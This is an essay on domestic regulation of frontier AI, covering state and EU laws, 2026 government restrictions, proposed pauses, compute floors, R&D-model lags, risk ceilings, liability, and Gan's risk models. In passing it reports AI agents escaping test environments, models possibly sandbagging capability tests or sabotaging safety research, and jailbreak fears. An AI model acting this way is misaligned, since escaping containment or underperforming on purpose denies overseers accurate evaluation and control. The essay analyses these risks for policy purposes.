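A government can slow AI companies on its own territory by passing a law and taking violators to court, without building controls into their chips. The law might limit speed directly, for instance by capping the share of its chips a company may use for research. Or it might require tests, reports and audits, which slow a company only if they take up time or reveal something that makes it hold back. California, New York and Illinois have all chosen such requirements, as has the European Union for the most part, while direct limits are still only proposals.

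### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, and what it would do about them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

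A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before it releases a new model, and every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains a clause that comes close to slowing AI development by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework says it will withhold any model that passes a certain capability threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would only have to meet this publication requirement.

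The fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set much higher penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the earlier bill capped fines at 10 per cent of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a training run that cost $100 million, those caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

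New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk adds that this office and the state's attorney general will share enforcement. Illinois followed in July and went further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

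| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Annual outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
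| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

The European law grants the strongest powers of the four. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. If the European Commission has serious concerns, it can tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer that refuses. This could delay a release in Europe, but the developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

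### Do these duties slow anyone down?

The American duties probably take up little of a company's time. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers that compliance programmes built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, with no significant new spending for more than a year. The audit will take more work. A company may not hire an auditor in which it has a financial interest, and few firms know both auditing and frontier AI. The company also may not make payment depend on the result, and it must show the auditor unredacted documents.

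But the auditor checks whether the company substantially complied with the law, which largely means whether it published a framework and followed it. A company with a lax framework could pass. The audit is also annual, so a company doesn't have to wait for it before releasing a model.

The laws' threshold, like a fixed compute cap, will weaken as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today with a ninth of the compute, and fall outside the American laws. To prepare for this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

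New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force in 2026, so they are very unlikely to have delayed a model that year. The best-known delays had other causes. OpenAI stopped training after its agents escaped their test environments, and Anthropic chose to postpone its next model. The federal government also kept models from the public twice, both times without using a law written for frontier AI.

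On 12 June the US government used an export control, a rule about which technology foreigners may receive, to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, meaning get them to ignore their safety restrictions. Anthropic said nobody had shown it evidence of a broad jailbreak (TechRadar, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*). The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. It announced their return on 30 June, after promising to let federal authorities test future models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

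In the second case, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) gives 9 July as the public launch date, about two weeks later.

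These delays show that a government can stop a release within days. They are poor evidence that either measure slowed AI development, because neither stopped the companies from training models. A company that cannot sell a model may even have more chips free for research.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

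### Four ways to limit speed directly

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four direct limits that the US government could impose on its own companies: a temporary pause, compute floors, an R&D-model lag and a risk ceiling. The group wrote it in about a week, in response to the frontier employees' July letter, and calls the ideas tentative.

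The group would start with the simplest measure and move towards ones that work better but are harder to run. The government would first impose the pause as a stopgap, then replace it with either the floors or the lag, but not both. It would introduce the risk ceiling once it had competent risk assessors. If dangerous capabilities seemed far enough away, it could skip the pause.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists what a regulator would have to observe under each rule:

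| Option | Example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes |
| R&D-model lag | Researchers may use only models at least nine months old | Which model does capability research |
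| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

#### The pause

Under the pause, companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. An inspector could check this fairly easily, because any large job that wasn't for a customer would be a violation. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause. They might generate training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

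A pause that sends every chip to customers is simple, but it also stops safety research that needs chips. Gan therefore also studies a version in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. The regulator would then have to confirm that this compute was really used for safety, which is the main difficulty with the second option.

#### Compute floors

The two floors would leave 5 per cent of a company's compute for improving its models. Auditors with employee-level access would check that the customers were real, because a company could otherwise pay an outside firm to run its models, generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or to train on data from customers.

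Safety research is harder to define. A better way to supervise a model may also make the model more useful, and the company knows more about its own experiments than the regulator does. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost of research that its competitors could also use. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

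This would remove much of the temptation to cheat, but it could make the research worse. Some of the most useful safety experiments involve a company's newest methods, which it won't want to publish. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design and have auditors rule on further requests. It would start with a safety floor of about 5 per cent, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it. Once the rules were working, it would raise the floor towards 25 per cent.

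Like a cap on the research share, the floors would lose their effect as total compute grew. If compute doubles every six months, a company that cut research from 50 to 5 per cent of its compute would return to its original amount of research compute after about 20 months. This would take only 14 months if the published safety work helped capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on research, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling.

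Research would also slow by less than the cut in compute. In Gan's example, a company needs four times the research compute to work twice as fast, so a tenfold cut would reduce its speed to about a third.

The regulator would therefore have to keep adjusting the floors. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring each company's internal models on a common scale and tightening the floors if scores rise too quickly. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumped.

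#### The nine-month lag

Companies could still train and sell new models during the lag. If a company finished a model in each of January, April, July and October, its researchers in October could use only the January model, three generations behind the newest. If self-improvement shortened the interval between models to one month, they would be nine generations behind. The rule therefore restricts research most when progress is fastest. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule because, if they are right, it would burden companies little.

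The lag would also give the public time with a model before that model helped build its successor. It would delay when a model could sabotage safety research or pass its own goals on to the next one. The lag would be about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

To enforce the lag, auditors would have to recognise when a model was doing AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. A commenter on the project's post objected that it is hard to say when training ends, because companies often keep adjusting a model after its first release. If every adjustment restarted the lag, researchers might never have a model they could legally use, but if none did, a company could keep improving an old model indefinitely. The commenter also feared that capabilities would build up without enough real-world experience of how well the new models behaved.

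#### The risk ceiling

The ceiling would apply to risk instead of compute. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay under the ceiling.

The AI Futures Project's example of a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe comes from a rough judgement of what the United States could achieve without losing its lead to China. This is very high, since if three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 30 per cent. The AI Futures Project contrasts the figure with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

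A ceiling would reward a company for whatever made its work safer, such as choosing a less efficient design that people can inspect more easily, spending more on monitoring, or withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers. A compute floor would give it no extra freedom for doing any of these. Under a ceiling, the company could also move faster whenever it had strong evidence that this was safe.

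All of this depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. METR's assessment of frontier companies, which the AI Futures Project cites as a forerunner, contained no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could pressure them to fail a company it disliked. By contrast, a floor of 70 per cent applies equally to everyone, and an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch because the records would show it.

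Gan also points out that a government trying to stay ahead of a rival has to limit delay as well as danger, and the two limits may conflict. In his scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and the country can accept a delay of 12 months, so it has 30 months in total. Without better protection, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take roughly 17 months.

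That fits into 30 months only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. The true minimum is higher because the company also needs chips to build the model. No one has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator who promised both a ceiling and a deadline might have to break one of those promises. Compute floors avoid the conflict by fixing the pace and leaving the risk uncertain.

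### Could the government do this today?

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down now, with almost no preparation. A reader of its post replied that no statute permits this. Federal agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and no existing law mentions compute shares or caps on capability.

That leaves two broad statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency, but the reader pointed out that the Supreme Court had recently ruled, six to three, that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct production for national defence, but it is meant to increase production, and a court might not accept its use to restrict data centres.

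A new regulation would normally take another 12 to 24 months of public consultation, after which companies could sue to block it. A new statute would have to pass several committees and win 60 votes in the Senate before an agency could begin. The reader estimated that the whole process would take four to six years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to fully automate coding between 2027 and 2030, and they are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile at that point.

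Other readers answered that Congress can pass a law in days during an emergency, as it did after the September 2001 attacks and during the Covid pandemic. One recommended drafting a bill now so it would be ready after the next serious incident, much as the Enron scandal led to new accounting rules within about eight months. Another argued that the executive branch already restricts models without clear legal authority, citing its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI.

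The objection seems right about current law, and the AI Futures Project partly concedes it, saying that some of its options may need approval from Congress. Creating an agency with the power to compel audits might need it too. The estimate of four to six years is less convincing, because it assumes that politicians would move no faster in a crisis than on an ordinary bill. One reply is that a president can simply act, but that would lose much of what makes domestic regulation attractive. If a company can't tell which rule it has broken and a court can't review the decision, the government could use its power over AI development for any purpose.

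Even a statute passed in a week would need people able to enforce it. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies and the government to try out a safety floor of 5 to 20 per cent now, and to settle in advance who the auditors would be and what they could see. At present, auditors have access only if the companies consent. A reader contrasted this with banking, where the law gives examiners a right of entry that a bank can't withdraw when the findings start to cost it money. Illinois has taken a small step in that direction by making audits compulsory, and a legislature could later extend such audits to how companies use compute.

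### A regulator that decides case by case

Plans from 2023 would have created the regulator first and let it write many of the rules. In one of them, a federal agency would license the most advanced AI systems, track who owned large clusters of chips, and predict what coming models could do. Weather models, self-driving software and other systems with no catastrophic potential would get quick approval. The agency could order a company to stop dangerous work. In an emergency it could halt development across the country, but the president and eventually Congress would have to confirm the decision.

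The plan's author didn't want a pause at the time. He thought a short one would mostly delay training runs that companies had already scheduled, and that they would stockpile chips and improve their algorithms in the meantime. He wanted the government to be able to see danger coming and to have a way to slow or stop development if needed.

This would solve part of the timing problem, because Congress would grant the power once, before anyone needed it. An agency could also respond to better algorithms without a new law. But the results would depend heavily on the agency's judgement. Sympathetic readers said they couldn't evaluate the plan without knowing whether the agency would recognise dangerous projects and leave harmless ones alone. Large companies might also capture the agency. The plan's remedies were strict conflict-of-interest rules, published disagreements between the agency's head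 and its licensing judges, and an internal office to represent the public.

Another plan from the same debate began with steps governments could already take: enforcing existing laws against harmful uses of AI, requiring developers to register large models, and building up the staff to monitor them. Every country would also immediately pass a law banning models larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. The delay before the ban took effect was meant to force governments to create that body in time. Governments had passed no such laws by the end of 2025. A deadline like this puts pressure on governments only after they have agreed to be bound by it, and getting them to agree was the hard part.

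The AI Futures Project's first three options leave officials less discretion than either plan. An auditor can check a company's records against a 70 per cent floor, and the company can dispute the count in court. The risk ceiling relies more on judgment, as the licensing agency does, but outside assessors exercise it instead of officials. The cruder rules are safer for anyone who mainly fears abuse of power, although they slow harmless work along with dangerous work.

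### Making companies pay for damage

Hanson and some other critics of regulation would rather let people sue AI companies for harm. Nobody would have to approve a model in advance, but companies would have to pay for harm they cause. A company that expects to pay may choose to develop AI more slowly.

Suppose a company believes that releasing a model today carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, so its expected liability is $100 million. If another month of testing would halve the risk, waiting would cut that liability by $50 million, and the company should wait if the month costs less than that. The company makes this calculation itself, so officials don't need to know anything about the model.

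The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company owns. If this company has only $2 billion to lose, its expected bill is $20 million, and a month of testing saves it only $10 million, although the public's expected loss hasn't changed. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or pay, so the threat of liability adds nothing to the company's own wish to survive. Gan's earlier work on races suggests that this wish isn't enough to make competing companies slow down. An AI takeover that left people alive might also leave no court able to enforce a judgment.

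Liability can still help indirectly, because small accidents and large ones may have the same causes. A company that had to pay for every escape from a test environment would have reason to build better ones. But this works only if victims sue. A reader of the AI Futures Project post noted that Hugging Face, the main victim of the July attack, has since agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, so a lawsuit against OpenAI looks unlikely. The Illinois law doesn't help here, since only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

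Compulsory insurance would reduce the dependence on lawsuits. Insurers would charge for risk before any accident, and could demand safeguards or refuse to cover a reckless project. Readers of the same post called the lack of such a requirement in the AI Futures Project's plan a serious omission, and mentioned a proposal for an insurer, owned jointly by the AI companies, that would also set safety standards. Compulsory insurance would be a sensible addition to direct limits but could not replace them, because an insurer can't pay out after an extinction either, and so has no financial reason to charge for that risk.

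### How far domestic force goes

Domestic law is still backed by force. A company that ignored a fine would face a court order, and if it ignored the order, police would eventually come to its data centre. But the company has no army to fight back with, and it can appeal to a court, which can reverse the decision if the government has made a mistake. An air strike on another country's data centre cannot be appealed or reversed, and the other country may strike back. Domestic regulation therefore almost completely avoids the worst hazard of enforcement, which is armed retaliation.

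The government could still abuse its power. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again, could also have obstructed the company's stock market listing. A company in that position may give in to demands unrelated to safety. Narrow rules, published evidence and a quick right of appeal would limit such abuse, but the June export controls offered little of these.

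Domestic law also has limited reach abroad, though it can cover companies based elsewhere. Illinois's law applies to any developer that meets its thresholds and builds, releases or operates a frontier model even partly in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it just by moving its head office. A limit on compute is easier to escape, because a company can put its chips abroad. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count the compute of all the company's subsidiaries worldwide, and either trust foreign records or send auditors to check them.

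Belrose expects some researchers to move abroad, but others might start a new company at home. A well-funded laboratory with no products would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. A rule requiring it to use 70 per cent of its compute for customers would also make little sense if it had no customers. A direct limit would therefore have to apply to anyone with enough chips, whatever their revenue.

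Existing foreign companies are the larger problem. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers rely partly on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Slowing the American companies would therefore slow their Chinese rivals somewhat. The MIRI drafters estimated that catching up would take only half as long.

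America's lead may also be less secure than it looks, since American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined state. If they raced ahead, China might obtain the results soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while working urgently on security could even leave America further ahead at the most dangerous levels of capability. This is possible, but it depends on companies using the time for security, which a compute floor alone doesn't require. Without any Chinese restraint, the group expects domestic limits to gain about a year at most, after which the United States could lift them to stay ahead.

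## How much of a pause's risk reduction do softer measures keep?

The AI Futures Project expects American limits on AI to gain about a year at most unless China also holds back. Critics of softer measures think a year would change very little, because the same dangerous systems would arrive slightly later and nobody would understand them much better. If they are right, choosing a softer measure for fear of enforcement gives up almost everything a hard pause could offer. Whether they are right depends mainly on how fast extra time lowers the risk from AI. Gan's work shows what different measures would achieve under one set of assumptions.

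### The case that only a halt is enough

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher both work on MIRI's technical governance team, and Scher helped draft the MIRI treaty. (Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who warned that a pause might never end.) They favour a future in which countries build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and eventually use it for a global halt that could last decades. In a "US national project", the American government races to build superintelligence and take control of AI development worldwide. A "light-touch" world is much like today's, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. In the fourth scenario, rival states might hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

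They rate each future on four risks. Lock-in means a harmful order that nobody can undo, such as a global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

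Barnett and Scher object to partial limits partly because they think researchers may need decades to learn how to shape the goals of advanced AI reliably, so a one-year delay would leave most of the problem unsolved. During that year, researchers would keep finding algorithms that need less compute, projects on untracked or scattered chips would go undetected, and other countries would keep developing AI. Even if the United States stopped completely, Barnett and Scher expect that others would eventually build systems that nobody could control.

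According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that even the cleverest people alive could solve alignment, and would use a halt to find ways of making people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. A softer measure that gains a year or two is therefore close to useless for someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

The table is weaker evidence than the argument because its ratings are the two researchers' judgements and none of the four futures describes a softer measure in any detail. The light-touch future comes closest, but its companies race with hardly any limits, which is very different from a world with compute floors or a year-long American pause. The low rating for war also applies only to a halt that every major power wants. If one refused, the others might have to threaten it, as the MIRI draft allows, and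 the halt would start to resemble the sabotage future, which has a high risk of war.

### What a few years could buy

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that AI could kill or disempower everyone and that preventing this may take a lot of restraint, but he thinks limited or temporary restraint can still make a real difference. He expects the first years of a slowdown to help most, because researchers would make the easiest progress first, and he hopes AI systems could do much of the research. A delay would then be worthwhile if the reduction in risk outweighed its downsides, even if alignment were still unsolved when it ended.

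Better algorithms could also undermine the long halt that the critics want. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A hidden project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to match a paused leader. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the larger project might take 17 to 47 months.

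Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people and chips would work on them, or faster if AI took over the research. Carlsmith concludes that hidden progress could make a pause lasting decades fail, but a pause of a few years could probably still work. The critics' preferred halt therefore depends heavily on an effective research ban, which is also the part most likely to need intrusive surveillance.

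Carlsmith's argument doesn't support softer measures in general. The few years of restraint he describes depend on a large coalition that controls chips, and he thinks the coalition may need the threat of cyber or military attack to back it up. He also thinks restraint should continue at each new level of capability instead of ending after a single pause. He concedes that someone who is very confident that only a ban lasting decades can save humanity has reason to concentrate on such a ban. He disagrees with the critics largely about how much safety the first few years would provide.

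### A model of the takeoff period

Gan gives a single leading developer the same growing compute as his racing companies. At full speed, the developer also divides it as they do, with half going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. Capability research also speeds up as the models improve, because they help with it. The developer therefore needs 15 months to cover the first half of the distance but only 3 months to cover the rest.

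The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up for as long as the model exists. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on the size of the advance, not on how long the advance takes.

Safety knowledge reduces both. In symbols, the danger per month is

(*a* + *b* × *v*) × *e*⁻ᵏ

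where *a* is the state hazard, *b* is the step hazard for each unit of progress, *v* is the speed of progress, and *k* is the stock of safety knowledge. What researchers learn about today's model also protects every later one. A month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, and a year removes about 64 per cent. Extra chips help less and less. Raising the safety share fivefold, to 25 per cent, makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

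In this model, slowing down reduces risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time. A developer that moves at half speed still takes all the same steps and spends twice as long with each dangerous AI model. If safety research achieved nothing, one version of the compute floors would raise the leader's own risk by 5.4 percentage points, and an R&D-model lag would raise it by 16.8 points.

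Besides the 75 per cent risk at full speed, Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the judgement that good regulation could cut that risk to about 40 per cent. He chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the same improvement:

1. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − *e*^(−1.386) = 0.75.
2. A year of safety research multiplies the later hazard by 0.356, which leaves 0.493.
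3. Waiting for a year with the first model adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.
4. A total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The high value of a year is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. A critic who thinks alignment needs decades would reject the 8.3 per cent a month figure, and nothing else in the model would persuade them otherwise. The model is more useful for comparing measures if the reader already accepts that a year of research helps.

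The papers are also single-author preprints. Gan says he used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and that he checked all the output.

### Adding a rival that keeps racing

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country, six months behind the leader. This follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less left to copy as it caught up, so it would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. The follower builds safety knowledge at only half the leader's normal rate.

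Gan then calculates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. A mutual pause stops both countries. A hard pause that everyone obeyed would have the same effect in the model, because the follower's reasons for stopping don't matter. The last two columns show each measure's reduction in risk as a fraction of the reduction from a mutual pause.

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe | Share kept of a 12-month mutual pause's reduction | Share kept of a 24-month mutual pause's reduction |
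|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | None | None |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | – | 100% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | 100% | 73% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, freed research chips go to safety | 29% | 96% | 70% |
| Compute floors that leave 5% for capability research, with 25% for safety | 41% | 74% | 53% |
| Safety floor of 25%, taken only from customers | 57% | 43% | 32% |
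| Leader pauses for 12 months, all chips serve customers | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | None, risk rises | None, risk rises |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | None, risk rises | None, risk rises |

By these figures, a 12-month pause by the leader alone achieves nearly as much as a pause by both countries, so the critics are wrong about the first year. The leader restarts with four times its original compute, just as the follower catches up. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace, so the leader pulls ahead again.

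But the unilateral pause leaves no margin for error. A leader that misjudged the follower's progress by a month or two would lose its lead. The leader also could not extend the pause if safety research went badly. Two countries that both kept their promise could continue, which lowers the risk from 27 per cent after 12 months to 7 per cent after 24 and 2.3 per cent after 36. A unilateral pause mainly gives up this option to continue.

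In Gan's model, how the leader uses its chips matters far more in the first year than whether the follower also stops. A year-long pause leaves a 29 per cent risk if the leader moves its freed research chips to safety work, and a 71 per cent risk if it uses every chip to serve customers. The customer version is easier to inspect but adds 42 percentage points of risk, while letting the follower race adds two.

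The compute floors keep about three quarters of the benefit of a year-long mutual pause. They reduce the risk from the leader's systems from 67 percentage points to 11, but increase the risk from the follower's systems from 13 points to 31. Stricter floors would increase the follower's risk further. If they left only 0.85 per cent of compute for capability research, the leader would take 47 months to finish, and its systems would account for 4 points of risk while the follower's accounted for 64.

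A foreign rival therefore changes how strict a domestic rule should be. The common limit of 0.06 per cent on capability research worked well for Gan's racing companies, but it would let a foreign follower overtake them after about 13.6 months. If companies kept safety research at 5 per cent, the best common limit would be 2.5 per cent, and the risk would still be 57 per cent.

Better security would let the leader pause for longer. If the leader halved the rate at which its ideas reach the follower, it could pause for 15.2 months, and the risk after the longest safe pause would fall from 29 to 18 per cent. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, perhaps through export controls, would allow a pause of 13.5 months and reduce the risk to 24 per cent. Gan doesn't estimate what either step would cost or whether it is feasible, but protecting secrets at home would at least require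 no force against another state.

A slower takeoff makes all the pauses less effective. If takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the risk would be 87 per cent in a race, 26 per cent after a 24-month mutual pause, and 49 per cent after the best unilateral pause. The unilateral pause would keep about 62 per cent of the 24-month mutual pause's risk reduction, compared with 70 per cent in the main scenario.

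Gan is less worried than Belrose about a sudden jump when a pause ends. In his model, the leader uses the stored-up chips to move quickly through the levels where state hazard is highest, so an early pause would lower the leader's own risk by almost five points even if nobody learned anything during it. He acknowledges that this would change if danger grew faster than speed. That would probably hurt compute floors less, because they involve no sudden restart.

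### Why the risk ceiling and the R&D-model lag backfire

When the leader has no rival, the ceiling lowers its risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the lag lowers it to 68 per cent. With a racing follower, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the lag raises it to 87 per cent, because both rules delay the leader at the worst time.

At full speed, the monthly danger stays under the ceiling for the first 13 months, so the rule has no effect until near the end, when the leader already has a powerful model. It then slows development just enough to keep the danger at the limit, and the leader spends many months with very dangerous models. The follower, which faces no ceiling, uses those months to copy the leader's ideas and build similar models with much less safety knowledge. The part of the global risk that comes from the follower rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

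The limit is also fairly loose. Across three companies, it allows a hazard of 4.9 per cent a month. A developer that stayed at the limit for 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The lag also delays the leader mostly late in the takeoff period, because it restricts research most when models are improving fastest. The follower's share of the risk rises to 36 points. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, including the early months when waiting is fairly safe.

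Gan's result is a good reason to be suspicious of late delays, but it doesn't settle the matter. In his work without a rival, Gan sets the lag at 21 months so that it uses up the same year of lead as the other rules. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months, which would slow the leader less. He also repeats that comparison under ten different assumptions about safety research:

| Rule | Change in the leader's own risk across the ten versions |
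|---|---|
| Compute floors | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Risk ceiling | Anything from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |
| R&D-model lag | Anything from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |

The rules that take effect late do well when stronger models make safety research much more productive, which people who want to save a pause for later often expect. The AI Futures Project was also more optimistic than Gan about caps. It estimated that regulation could cut the risk to 40 per cent under a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assigned that estimate to an early pause instead, and his own version of a cap performs much worse.

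### Does the danger end when one country finishes?

All the global figures so far assume that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one completes the takeoff period. The winner might use its AI to protect everyone, for example. If the follower instead has to go through the whole dangerous period itself, the results look far worse:

| Measure | Danger ends with the first arrival | Each country must finish safely |
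|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors, 5% for capability research | 41% | 86% |
| Compute floors, 0.85% for capability research | 67% | 67% |

A 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 7 per cent if the leader's arrival ends the danger and 79 per cent if it doesn't. The leader enters its last and most dangerous months with a large stock of safety knowledge. The follower has learned only half as fast as the leader normally would, so if the danger continues, it has to take the same steps with much less protection.

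The very strict floors, which looked poor before, now do better than the mutual pause. They slow the leader so much that both countries finish at about the same time, after nearly four years. Much of the follower's progress comes from the leader, so the floors also slow the follower and give it more time to build its own safety knowledge.

The more hopeful column may also depend on coercion that isn't obvious. Gan gives "defensive intervention" as an example of how the first arrival could end the danger for both countries. If that means using superhuman technology to stop a rival's AI programme, the rival may resist, and the softer measure has only postponed the dangers of enforcement until after the race.

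Sharing safety research would be a gentler way to get some of the same protection. Suppose each country must finish safely and the leader pauses for 12 months. The risk falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety at the leader's full-speed rate, and to 47 per cent if it keeps its slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. With compute floors that leave 7.7 per cent for capability research, the risk falls from 90 per cent to 51 per cent in the first case and 35 per cent in the second. Carlsmith warns that shared safety research can reveal commercial and military secrets, though he thinks sharing it is easier to manage than sharing everything a safety inspector would need to see.

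### Learning first and building later

A government that promises to limit both danger and delay needs safety research to make the final model acceptable in time. In Gan's 30-month scenario, danger must fall 57-fold, or about 5.8 halvings, which takes at least 17.2 months even if every chip is used for safety research. At the usual 5 per cent share of chips, it would take nearly four years. Because of diminishing returns, increasing the share 20-fold makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

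Using every chip for safety leaves none to build the final model, so Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving capabilities and spends all its compute on safety. It then follows its original 18-month development schedule, reaching every milestone a year late.

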